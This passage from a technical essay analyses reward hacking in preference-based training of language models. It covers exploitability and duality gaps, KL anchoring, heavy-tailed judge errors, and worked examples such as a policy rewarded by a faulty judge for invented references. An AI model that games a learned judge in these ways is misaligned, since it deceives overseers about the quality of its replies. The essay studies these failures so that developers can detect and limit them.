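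*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a comparison of this kind, although it still assumes a true reward. Its method compares the policy trained on a flawed proxy reward with a reference policy. People choose between examples of each policy's behaviour, and the method uses their choices to correct the proxy reward, mainly by lowering it where unwanted behaviour scored too highly. In preference training, the natural policy to compare with is the reference policy μ, because it stays fixed and a developer could release it instead. Comparing with μ alone would still miss the 60% of people who prefer a to c, so it makes sense to include earlier versions too. A later section considers exploitability, which avoids having to choose an opponent by looking for the worst one.

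Even when people agree completely on how to rank the replies, policies may have no consistent level of quality, as in Munos and colleagues' dice example. Always giving the best reply still beats every other policy, but anchored training usually stops at a mixture of replies, and mixtures may have no consistent order.

### Whose preferences count as the true ones?

So far we have taken P* as given. There are at least three candidates for it, and the same change to a model can be a hack under one and an improvement under another.

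The first candidate is a single person. If that person's choices between replies are perfectly consistent, each probability in P* is 0, ½ or 1. But the verdict then depends on which person is chosen. In Munos and colleagues' example with three annotators, a model that changes its reply from a to c gives the first annotator their favourite reply instead of their least favourite, but gives the other two a reply they like less. An assistant that adapts to each user could use that user's preferences as P*. A developer who trains one model for everybody needs some way to combine their preferences.

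The second candidate is a population average, which is how Munos and colleagues interpret the preference function. Brandl and Brandt give an argument for it. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a reasonable rule turns people's rankings into a transitive group ranking, and compares any two options without regard to the others, it must make one person a dictator. Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and allow mixtures of replies, but keep Arrow's other conditions. They also require everyone to count equally and assume that preferences over mixtures have Fishburn's form. With at least five replies and a sufficiently varied range of possible preferences, only one rule meets these conditions. Under that rule, the better of two policies is the one with the higher win rate, averaged over the whole population.

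The argument is a good reason to average votes, but Brandl and Brandt point out that averaging ignores how strongly each person feels. It also doesn't settle whose votes to include. Suppose 60% of a company's annotators prefer a to c, but only 45% of its users do. Moving from a to c would then be a hack by the annotators' votes and an improvement by the users'. Developers can tell a judge error from a sampling error by asking the annotators to vote again. If the new votes contradict the judge, the judge has made an error. If only the users' votes contradict it, the judge has learned the annotators' preferences correctly, but the developer has sampled the wrong people.

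The third candidate is a better-informed judge, such as the same people with more time, expertise or tools. Suppose a reply with an invented reference beats an honest reply in 70% of quick comparisons, but in only 20% after people have looked the reference up. If P* is the quick verdict, a judge that predicts 70% is exactly right and a model that invents references hasn't hacked anything, but if P* is the verdict after checking, inventing references is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar problem with proofs, where a flawed evaluator may give a valid argument and a fabricated one the same score. Most people who worry about reward hacking have the informed verdict in mind, because the quick verdict doesn't count successful deception as hacking, and that is what they care about most.

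Skalse and colleagues also consider a proxy that describes a narrow task when the true reward is broad human values. Their theorem implies that such a proxy is always hackable. The proof for preferences leads to the same conclusion for a judge that compares summaries only for accuracy, if P* also reflects whether they are kind, legal or safe to act on. The judge would be unhackable only if its margins were proportional to those of P* on every pair, which is very unlikely.

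Experimenters often use a larger language model as the informed judge, as Munos and colleagues did with PaLM 2 Large. This makes hacking cheap to measure, but it can miss errors that both models share. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly argues that when AI judges are used for training, their verdicts only approximate human values and carry over the judges' blind spots. If the training judge and the larger model both favour confident but wrong answers, their preferences agree and the hacking goes undetected. The obvious remedy is to have people check a sample of prompts, although replies can also change the people who read them, as a later section discusses.

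The choice of P* also affects whether a true reward exists. Chawla and colleagues asked language models about city populations and got answers that no single ranking could reproduce, but a judge with an atlas would rank the cities correctly. On such questions, better information removes the cycle, and the ordinary definition of reward hacking applies again. But when people disagree about which joke is funnier, even full information may not bring them to a common ranking.

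## Is a policy that no rival beats safe from hacking?

A policy that no rival beats is safe only if people's preferences determine which policy beats which. Under the faulty judge's preferences, no rival beats a policy that always answers c, yet 60% of people prefer a. If no rival beats a policy under people's preferences, moving to it from any other policy cannot be preference hacking, because hacking requires people to prefer the earlier policy.

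### Exploitability and the duality gap

The *exploitability* of a policy is the best rival's win rate against it, minus one half:

exploitability(π) = max over π' of P(π' ≻ π) − ½

Exploitability is never negative, since a rival can copy the policy and win half the time, and it is zero exactly when the policy is a von Neumann winner. As before, we only need to check rivals that always give the same reply. Under people's preferences in the running example, always answering a has an exploitability of 0.2, because b beats a 70% of the time. Exploitability is 0.4 for always answering b and 0.1 for always answering c.

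Papers on preference games usually report the *duality gap* instead. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, define it as

gap(π) = max over π₁ of P(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P(π ≻ π₂)

The two terms of the gap carry the same information because P(π ≻ π₂) = 1 − P(π₂ ≻ π). The policy's win rate is therefore lowest against the rival that beats it most often. If that rival wins with probability w, the gap is w − (1 − w) = 2(w − ½), which is twice the exploitability. For a policy that always answers c, the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

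Papers define the gap differently, so a reported value means little without its formula. For games with many players, *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the most that one player can gain by switching policy while the others keep theirs. With a single opponent and no anchoring, this equals the exploitability, which is 0.1 for policy c. The two-sided gap for c would be 0.4 on the 2P − 1 scale that Swamy and colleagues use.

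The anchored game has its own duality gap, in which every policy is penalized for its distance from the reference policy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) defines the gap both with and without this penalty. When the anchored gap is zero, a rival can still win more than half the time. In the running example with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, always answering c beats the anchored equilibrium nearly 52% of the time.

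Averaging over prompts can hide severe failures on a few of them. If a policy is unbeatable on 98% of prompts but gives a reply that everyone rejects on the other 2%, its exploitability is only 0.01.

### An unfinished optimiser or a wrong judge

Every policy has one exploitability under the learned preference P̂ and another under the true preference P*.

| Under the judge | Under people | Example | Diagnosis |
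|---|---|---|---|
| low (0) | low (0) | The von Neumann winner, with a judge that matches people | Training has succeeded |
| high (0.4) | high (0.4) | Always b, with the faulty judge | Training has not finished |
| low (0) | high (0.1) | Always c, with the faulty judge | The judge was wrong |
| high (0.23) | low (0) | The von Neumann winner for people's preferences, with the faulty judge | The judge is wrong, and more training would do harm |

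High exploitability under the judge means that more optimisation could still improve the policy by the judge's standard. Developers can fix this with more steps, a wider search or weaker anchoring, without new human data. If exploitability is low under the judge but high under people, more optimisation cannot help. Only new comparisons from people would reveal that they prefer a to c.

An imperfect judge can still be useful while a policy is bad. Moving from b to c with the faulty judge cuts true exploitability from 0.4 to 0.1. The last row is a problem because a developer who monitors only the judge sees a policy that loses 73% of its comparisons with c, and so keeps training.

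Lower true exploitability does not rule out hacking either. In the running example, moving from a to c is a hack, yet it lowers true exploitability from 0.2 to 0.1, because a's strongest rival beats it by a wider margin than c's strongest rival beats c. Low true exploitability does limit the damage. If a policy's true exploitability is 0.1, at most 60% of people's votes would go to the model it replaced, whichever model that was. A later section covers how large true exploitability can be when the judge's errors are small.

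### Redrawing the overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve d(α − β log d). Both axes of the plot need replacing when no true reward exists.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train models to summarise Reddit posts, at three model sizes and seven anchoring strengths. They remarked that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for such methods. Instead of a gold score, they measured the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. The result was again a hump. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted it with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did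 about as well, so the evidence for the hump is better than the evidence for any exact formula.

A win rate against fixed replies is one substitute for the true score. The other is true exploitability, where lower is better. To see how they differ, suppose self-play with the faulty judge starts from a reference policy that gives each reply a third of the time, and proceeds in small steps without anchoring. The policy then passes through these stages:

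| Share of a, b and c | Exploitability under the judge | Exploitability under people | People's win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.23 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 19%, 22%, 59% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 54% |
| 12%, 14%, 74% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 56% |
| 5%, 5%, 89% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 58% |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 0 | 0.10 | 60% |

Exploitability as measured by the judge falls throughout training, while true exploitability halves and then rises back to its starting value, like the overoptimization curve turned upside down. It starts rising when b's share drops below one in seven, because from then on people's favourite reply to the policy is a, and training on the judge's preferences keeps making a less likely. The win rate against the reference never dips, so a developer who plotted only that would see steady progress.

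The two substitutes, win rate against the reference policy and exploitability, can also disagree from the first step, even when both are measured correctly. If the reference policy always answers a, moving to b raises the win rate against it from 50% to 70% but also raises true exploitability from 0.2 to 0.4. Most people would welcome the change, yet the new model is easier to beat, because c beats b 90% of the time. The win rate matters more to a developer deciding whether to replace the old model with the new one, while exploitability matters more to someone asking whether a much better answer exists. The two measures agree if people's choices follow a Bradley-Terry reward and every policy always gives one reply, because both then rank policies by reward.

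KL divergence is also a problematic choice for the horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, and that KL divergence can increase a lot without affecting reward. They concluded that it should not be used to compare optimisation methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. In a preference game, the policy's exploitability as measured by the judge can replace the proxy score, because training tries to reduce it.

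### Why self-play win rates are uninformative

By antisymmetry, a policy's win rate against itself is always one half, whether it is the von Neumann winner or a model that writes gibberish. The average win rate in a self-play log therefore stays at one half however training goes. A policy's win rate against its previous version can change, but when preferences are cyclic, it can stay above one half without any lasting progress.

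Developers can use the spread of win rates in the log to detect exploitability. If one sampled reply keeps winning 70% of its comparisons with the policy's other replies, the policy's exploitability under the judge is at least about 0.2. Developers should estimate that win rate on fresh comparisons, because the highest of many noisy win rates will usually exceed one half by luck, even at the equilibrium.

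### Searching for a stronger rival

True exploitability is hard to measure for a language model because it is defined against the best of all possible rivals. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens. Estimating the win rate against even one rival to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 human comparisons.

Any rival that beats the policy more than half the time does prove a lower bound on its exploitability, however the developer found that rival. A developer can look for one by freezing the policy and training an opponent against it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for Solly, an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Freezing Solly turns the game into an ordinary single-player learning problem, so a small network is enough for the opponent. The researchers trained a separate opponent for each seat at the table and used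 its average winnings per round to estimate exploitability. In a three-player version, these winnings fell to about 0.25 units against Solly's more advanced checkpoints, though a better opponent might have won more.

For a language model, searching for the best rival means running RLHF with the win rate against the frozen policy as the reward, and that reward can be hacked in the same way. Suppose a developer wants to measure how exploitable a policy is when it always answers a, and trains the rival with the faulty judge. The rival learns to answer c, which most people like less than a, so its wins don't show that the policy is exploitable. A rival that answered b would have shown it.

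Training may also fail to find a rival because the useful replies are rare. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a game for INPO, which learns only from replies sampled from its own current policy. In this game, INPO's anchored duality gap stays large until the number of samples is exponential in 1/τ. For τ = 0.01, their bound implies that with 95% probability the gap would still be large after about 900 million samples. They built the game to be difficult, and their result is about training a policy, but a rival that learns only from its own samples faces the same obstacle. They propose training an extra policy that looks for opponents in poorly explored parts of the game.

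Developers could also search for the judge's weak spots. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* trains two policies to produce pairs of replies on which five preference models disagree, then uses more reliable "oracle" labels to check for actual errors. Such replies could help developers build rivals that a search guided by the judge alone would miss.

### What a panel of models can show

Comparing the policy with a panel of existing models takes less compute. In a tournament run by Munos and colleagues, the RLHF model lost to the best Nash-trained model by enough to show that the RLHF model's exploitability under PaLM 2 Large's preferences is at least about 0.1. The tournament doesn't show how exploitable the winner is, or whether it is exploitable at all. All the models had the same starting point, and the Nash-trained ones also had the same judge, so the panel probably lacked a rival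 that could expose their shared mistakes.

Developers can build a stronger rival from a panel by letting it switch models between prompts. Suppose two models each tie with a policy overall, but one wins every comparison on half the prompts and the other wins every comparison on the remaining half. A rival that uses the winning model for each prompt always beats the policy, so the policy's exploitability is 0.5, the largest possible.

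However, when the winner is chosen separately for each prompt, part of its advantage is luck. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) addresses this in asymmetric matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match, the other wins if they differ, and a predictable player loses money. For each prompt, the paper uses half of a model's choices to select the opponent's best action and the other half to measure how much that action earns. The opponent's gain, as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, ranged from 15.9% against Gemini 3.8 Flash to 56.2% against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Most gains were much smaller once the models had access to a randomizer. With the randomizer, the gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 was −1.5%, but the bounds on the gain for an opponent that knew the model's exact probabilities were 0 and 14.3%. Even with two possible actions and known payoffs, it was unclear from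 the data whether this model was safe.

A panel can also grow. Balduzzi and colleagues solve for the equilibrium mixture of the current panel, train a new agent to beat that mixture, add the agent to the panel and repeat. Their method produced stronger panels than self-play in two resource-allocation games. When training can no longer produce an agent that beats the mixture, the mixture is hard to exploit, at least with that training method. With language models, each round would require a full training run.

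### Where published duality gaps come from

The exact duality gaps in papers on Nash learning come mostly from small invented games. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generate random preference matrices, with 10 replies for policies stored as tables and 100 for neural networks. They know every preference probability, so they can find the best reply against a policy by checking each reply. Their theory assumes that some equilibrium gives every reply a nonzero probability. This is unrealistic for text, where most possible replies should have zero probability at equilibrium. They report that they could not reproduce the result by fine-tuning a language model because they lacked the computing resources.

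Zhou and colleagues also run numerical simulations, but they compare their language models by win rates against one another, which measure performance against a panel of models, not the duality gap. Hosseini and colleagues prove a bound on the gap under P* and report win rates in their experiments.

Their Best-of-Nash method also shows how a gap of zero can mislead. It draws N replies to a prompt from the reference policy, has the judge compare every pair, and computes the equilibrium of that small game, so no sampled reply beats the resulting mixture under the judge. But the best rival may give a reply that wasn't sampled, and part of the proof deals with this mismatch. Suppose the reference policy in the running example gives reply a only 1% of the time. A sample of 64 replies then has a 53% chance of missing a. If such a sample contains b and c, the method always answers c. Even with a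 perfect judge, the gap is then zero on the sampled replies but 0.2 over all three.

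## What does keeping the policy close to a reference model change?

Anchoring limits how much more often a trained policy can give any one reply than the reference policy does. The limit is the same for a reply the judge wrongly favours as for one that people like, and it is very loose at the anchoring strengths used in published work. Anchoring also changes the solution of the game, which is no longer the von Neumann winner.

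### The anchored game

In the anchored game, a player who picks π against a rival's π' receives

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ)

Each player's payoff includes the rival's penalty as a bonus, so the two payoffs still sum to one. A player can't change the rival's penalty, so the solution is the same as if each player were penalised only for its own distance from μ.

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for anchoring. The preference model may be more accurate on replies like those of the reference policy, for example because that policy produced the training data, and developers may want to stay close to a policy they know to be safe. Ye, Xiong and colleagues analyse the same game in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024). They add that labellers may be careless or unrepresentative, and that the penalty stops the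 policy from settling on a single reply. In their account, the more a developer trusts the judge, the weaker the anchor should be, which means a smaller τ.

Against a fixed rival, a player faces the ordinary RLHF problem, with each reply's win rate against that rival as its reward. The exact solution from the first section therefore applies. At equilibrium the rival plays the same policy, which gives

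π(y) = μ(y) · exp(P̂(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy appears on both sides, so finding it takes repeated updates like those of Nash-MD. Zhou and colleagues identify it as a *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In such an equilibrium, players choose better options more often but do not always choose the best.

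Nash-MD's limit in the running example (42% a, 15% b and 43% c, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy) has this form. Against this policy, c wins about 10.7 percentage points more often than b. Dividing 0.107 by τ gives 1.07, and e^1.07 is about 2.9, which is the ratio of c's share to b's.

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Because the penalty curves upwards, a player's only best response to an equilibrium policy is that same policy. If there were two equilibria, π₁ and π₂, a player would therefore lower their payoff by switching from π₁ to π₂ against a rival playing π₁, and also by switching from π₂ to π₁ against a rival playing π₂. But the win rates in the two cases add up to one both before and after the switches, and the changes in penalty cancel, so the two losses add up to zero, which is impossible if both are positive.

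Without an anchor, two identical replies can split their probability in any proportion, so the game can have many equilibria. The anchor makes them split it as μ does. It also removes sudden jumps like the one described earlier, when the von Neumann winner dropped *a* entirely as the share of people who prefer *a* to *c* fell from 51% to 49%. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the same change lowers *a*'s share only from 36% to 34%.

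*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare replies through lists of features. It proves that when the penalty is strongly convex, as KL is, a policy trained on an estimated judge has an anchored duality gap at most proportional to the square of the judge's error. The constant in this bound increases as the anchor weakens.

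### How far can the policy move?

The form of the equilibrium keeps every reply between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) times as likely as it was under μ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so exp(P̂(y≻π)/τ) lies between 1 and e^(1/τ), and so does Z, its average over replies from μ.

The KL penalty also limits how far the equilibrium policy π can diverge from the reference model μ. At equilibrium, a player wins half the time and incurs a penalty of τ KL(π, μ). Switching to μ would remove the penalty, and the player's win rate could not fall below zero. Since switching can't improve the player's payoff, τ KL(π, μ) is at most ½, so the divergence is at most 1/(2τ).

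| τ | Most that any reply's probability can multiply | Largest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 5 |
| 0.02 | about 5 × 10²¹ | 25 |
| 0.008 | about 2 × 10⁵⁴ | 62.5 |
| 0.005 | about 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 100 |

If the reference model μ gives a reply once in a million attempts, a policy anchored with τ = 0.1 can give it at most 2.2% of the time. With τ = 0.05, the calculated cap is above 100%, so it doesn't limit that reply at all. In their summarisation experiments, Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 for the Nash methods and chose 0.008.

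Their RLHF model had τ = 0.05, but that value applies to rewards rather than win rates. A Bradley-Terry reward is in log odds, and between evenly matched replies one point of reward changes the win probability by only about 0.25. If they left the rewards on that scale, 0.05 corresponds to about 0.0125 on the scale of win rates for such replies, which is roughly one and a half times as strong an anchor as 0.008. For replies that the reward model scores far apart, the RLHF anchor is weaker, because a reward gap has no upper limit and a gap between win rates cannot exceed 1.

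The KL divergence here is summed over all the tokens in a reply, so 62.5 is smaller than it may seem. Ye and colleagues measured an average divergence of 456.4 between two of Google's Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. They also cite an RLHF run by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probability to the starting model's exceeded e^25, or about 70 billion. Capping this ratio at e^25 for every reply would require τ = 0.04, five times the value Munos and colleagues chose.

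These limits apply to the exact equilibrium. The cap of e^(1/τ) on each reply also holds throughout Nash-MD's exact updates if training starts from μ, because each update multiplies the existing log ratios by 1 − ητ and adds at most η to the spread between them. A neural network trained by policy gradient only approximates these updates, so the cap is not guaranteed for it.

### Heavy-tailed errors in a scalar reward

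With an ordinary reward model, keeping the policy close to the reference model may not cap the average reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the true quality of a reply plus an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, some policies have an average learned reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference model as close to zero as you like.

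These policies very rarely give replies whose scores contain enormous errors, and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Suppose the chance that a reply from μ scores above t is 1/t³. A policy that scores above 1,000 on 1% of its replies raises average reward by more than 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15. One that scores above a million on 0.001% of its replies raises it by at least as much, with a divergence of 0.0003. Unless true quality is heavy-tailed too, the replies users get are on average hardly better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

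This case cannot arise with win rates because they are bounded. Moving 1% of a policy's probability to other replies can raise its win rate by at most one percentage point, however the judge rates those replies. A policy therefore has to use an exploit often to gain much from it, which raises its KL divergence from the reference model. Pinsker's inequality implies that raising the win rate against a fixed rival by g requires a divergence of at least 2g². The same inequality limits how much a policy can lose under people's preferences. If the divergence is 0.02, no win rate, true or learned, can change by more than 10 percentage points.

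The advantage comes from bounding the payoff, not from comparing replies in pairs. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward also prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A preference method with an unbounded payoff loses this protection. In General Preference Optimization, the payoff is the log odds of winning, which have no upper limit unless the preference model imposes one.

It is also unclear how much this protection helps with current models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed, although one of the tests was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was very improbable under the reference model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from that model and gain only 0.026 points of reward. They suspect that overoptimization of the kind Gao and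 colleagues measured has another cause, a dependence between the reward model's error on a reply and the reply's quality.

Bounded payoffs do not remove that dependence. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is correct except for replies within one standard deviation of the mean. For those, it has random errors that average zero but are twice as spread out as quality. The highest scores then go to middling replies with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings quality back to average. A judge that compares pairs of replies could make the same kind of mistake if it were unreliable only on mediocre ones.

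A bounded error can also do damage. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the anchored equilibrium under the faulty judge gives c 94% of the time. That is less than three times its probability under the reference policy, far below the 22,000-fold cap. A later section covers what the caps imply about true preferences.

A bound on payoffs limits how bad a reply can look as well as how good. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Similarly, a dangerous reply can lose at most one comparison, the same as a reply that is slightly worse than its rival. If a policy gives a dangerous reply to one prompt in a thousand, those replies lower its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

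### What the anchor costs

The anchored equilibrium still gives poor replies that are common under μ, and it never gives a reply that μ never gives. Suppose the reference policy in the running example answers b 99% of the time, c 1% of the time, and never a. People prefer c to b by 90 to 10, so c's win rate is always 40 percentage points higher than b's. With τ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of c against b by e^4, or about 55. The trained policy still answers b 64% of the time, and it never answers a, although 60% of people prefer a to c.

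A rival that always answered c would win 76% of comparisons with this policy. The policy is nevertheless an equilibrium, because the rival would pay 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46 for its distance from μ, leaving it with 0.30. The policy itself wins half its comparisons and pays 0.10, leaving it with 0.40. In general, the anchored equilibrium guarantees only that

P̂(π' ≻ π) ≤ ½ + τ [KL(π', μ) − KL(π, μ)]

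for every rival π'. "Unbeaten" now means that no rival wins by enough to pay for its extra distance from μ.

For long replies this guarantee can be weak even when τ is small. If μ gives each token of a 50-token summary a probability of 1/e, or about 37%, the summary's probability is e^(−50). With τ = 0.008, a rival that always gave this summary would incur a penalty of 0.4, so the inequality allows it to win up to 90% of comparisons. Exploitability without the penalty is therefore a more informative measure of a trained policy's quality. Papers that report only the anchored gap leave out the exploitability that the penalty allows, which Chen and colleagues call an unavoidable bias in the original game's duality gap.

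### Where the judge is unsure

KL divergence measures distance from the reference policy μ, not how reliable the judge is. It penalizes two replies equally if μ gives them equally often, even if the judge learned from thousands of comparisons involving replies like one of them and none like the other. The data may also come from a different model. In Ye and colleagues' comparison of the Gemma models, the larger model wrote the replies for the dataset and the smaller one was to be trained on it. Staying close to the smaller model would keep the policy away from many of the replies the judge evaluates most reliably.

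Ye and colleagues warn that fitting a preference model to a fixed dataset and then solving the anchored game typically leads to severe overoptimization. They instead take a pessimistic approach. They keep every preference function that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one, and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable combination of rival and preference function.

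Suppose the data in the running example contain so few comparisons of a and c that the share of people who prefer a to c could be anything from 20% to 60%. If nothing keeps it close to a reference model, the pessimistic policy answers c six times in seven and b once in seven. Whatever the true share, it wins at least 44% of comparisons, compared with 40% for always answering c. Including some b helps because a might beat c, and b beats a. Under people's actual preferences, the policy's exploitability is 0.06, compared with 0.10 for always answering c. Ye and colleagues' guarantee for this approach depends on how well the data cover the replies of the target policy and its rivals, which the next section discusses.

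Developers can also replace the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues list several alternatives, including the chi-squared divergence, which they say provably mitigates overoptimization. This divergence is the average squared difference between π(y)/μ(y) and 1 over replies sampled from μ. With this penalty, a reply's ratio rises linearly with its win rate instead of exponentially, and it can never exceed 1 + 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 that limit is 6, although the same τ doesn't represent the same strength under both penalties. The chi-squared penalty can also reduce the probability of poor replies to exactly zero, which KL never does. It still measures distance from μ, so, like KL, it ignores where the judge is unsure.

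### Loosening the anchor

The simplest way to approach the von Neumann winner is to reduce τ, but a method can also keep τ fixed and move the anchor. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, solve the anchored game, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. They prove that each round brings the policy closer in KL divergence to the equilibrium of the original game, and that the sequence converges to it. For people's preferences in the running example, starting from a uniform reference policy with τ = 0.1, the rounds give:

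| Round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| 2 | 52% | 9% | 38% |
| 3 | 60% | 9% | 31% |
| 5 | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| Limit | 57% | 14% | 29% |

The policy spirals in towards the limit, so an individual reply's share can overshoot.

Researchers who train agents to play games use similar techniques. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) cites earlier proofs that periodically moving the anchor, or gradually reducing τ, leads to the Nash equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that such proofs exist for regularised Nash dynamics, but that there are no known ones for magnetic mirror descent, the method Wang and colleagues adapted. Wang and colleagues' own proof assumes that training at least approximately solves each anchored game before the anchor moves.

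Other methods avoid moving the anchor. Zhou and colleagues prove that their method can get within any chosen duality gap of the original equilibrium in a number of steps roughly inversely proportional to that gap. Chen and colleagues use no anchor but assume, as described earlier, that some equilibrium gives every reply a nonzero probability.

Wang and colleagues object that the equilibrium under a fixed anchor may not reflect people's true preferences. That is a good reason to move the anchor if the judge agrees with people, but otherwise moving it removes a protection against the judge's errors. Each round can multiply a reply's probability by up to e^(1/τ), so after n rounds the reply can be up to e^(n/τ) times as likely as under the original model. With the faulty judge and τ = 0.1, c's share rises from 33% to 94% in the first round and to 99.7% in the second.

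## How much harm can errors in the learned preference model do?

If the judge's probabilities are within ε of people's on every pair of replies, the policy that training finds wins at least ½ − ε of its comparisons with any rival. But developers cannot check every pair, and usually know only the judge's average error on replies from a model like the reference policy μ. Training can turn a tiny average error into a large loss.

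### Errors that are small on every pair

Suppose P̂(y≻y') and P*(y≻y') never differ by more than ε. A win rate between two policies is an average of these probabilities, so the judge's figure and the true one also differ by at most ε. If π̂ is the equilibrium under the judge without anchoring, no rival π' beats it more than half the time by the judge's count. Therefore

P*(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ P̂(π̂ ≻ π') − ε ≥ ½ − ε

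The true exploitability of π̂ is at most ε. If training stops early and π̂ still has exploitability δ under the judge, the bound becomes δ + ε.

No better bound can be proved from ε alone. Suppose a and c are the only replies, people prefer a by 60 to 40, and the judge rates them equal, so its error is 0.1. Every policy is then an equilibrium under the judge, including one that always answers c. People prefer that policy's reply to a only 40% of the time, which is 0.1 below an even split. If the judge rated c very slightly higher than a, always answering c would be the only equilibrium.

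In the full running example, the loss is much smaller than the bound. The judge estimates that c beats a 80% of the time, but the true figure is 40%, so ε is 0.4. Always answering c still has a true exploitability of only 0.1, because the judge put c 0.3 above an even chance and the first 0.3 of the error only cancelled that margin. The loss to a rival is always the judge's error on that comparison minus the judge's margin, so the worst case requires a large error on a comparison the judge rates as nearly tied. Errors in comparing a with b don't affect the loss here, because the final policy gives neither reply.

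Anchoring reduces the harm from small errors because, as Lee and colleagues proved, the anchored loss grows with the square of the judge's error. The argument is short when no error exceeds ε. Let π̂ now be the anchored equilibrium, and let d be the share of probability that must move to turn π̂ into the rival. The value of d ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no reply in common.

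1. The judge cannot be wrong about a policy's win rate against itself, which is always one half. Only the share d can contribute an error, and the error in the win rate is at most 2εd.
2. Under the judge, the rival's anchored payoff falls short of one half by τ times its KL divergence from π̂. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at least 2τd².

The true anchored loss is therefore at most 2εd − 2τd², which reaches its maximum of ε²/(2τ) at d = ε/(2τ). With τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.0125, a quarter of the plain bound. When ε is above 2τ, the plain bound of ε is tighter. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues chose, the squared bound is tighter only if every error is below 1.6 percentage points.

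Lee and colleagues' version averages the error over the trained policy's own replies, but it still compares each one with the opposing reply on which the judge's error is greatest.

### Errors that are small on average

Call the judge's average error ε̄, where both replies in each pair come from μ. Suppose that the trained policy and its rival each give every reply at most R times as often as μ does. Any given pair of replies then comes up at most R² times as often when these two policies meet as it does in the test data. The average error grows by at most the same factor, so

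P*(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ ½ − R² ε̄

In the running example with a uniform reference policy, the judge is wrong by 0.4 on two of the nine equally likely ordered pairs, which makes ε̄ about 0.09. A policy that always gives one reply gives it three times as often as μ does. The bound on its loss is then 9 × 0.09, or about 0.8, but its actual loss is 0.1.

The previous section showed that R is at most e^(1/τ) at the anchored equilibrium. The same bound holds for the strongest rival in the anchored game, so the average error can grow by a factor of up to e^(2/τ). This factor is about 7.4 at τ = 1 and about 5 × 10⁸ at τ = 0.1.

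The real damage is usually smaller than this, but it can still grow exponentially. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad reply z once in a thousand attempts. People always prefer any other reply to z, and they are indifferent between the others. The judge is right about the others but thinks z always wins. Its average error on pairs from μ is only 0.002. At the anchored equilibrium, the judge's win rate for z is always half a point above that of any other reply, so training multiplies the odds of z by e^(1/(2τ)):

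| τ | Largest possible growth of the error, e^(2/τ) | How often the trained policy gives z | True exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.2% | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁸ | 13% | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 96% | 0.48 |
| 0.02 | 3 × 10⁴³ | almost always | 0.50 |

A developer who tested this judge on 1,000 pairs from μ would expect to see z about twice. Training with it does modest harm at τ = 0.1, but at τ = 0.05 it produces a model that loses nearly every comparison with an ordinary reply.

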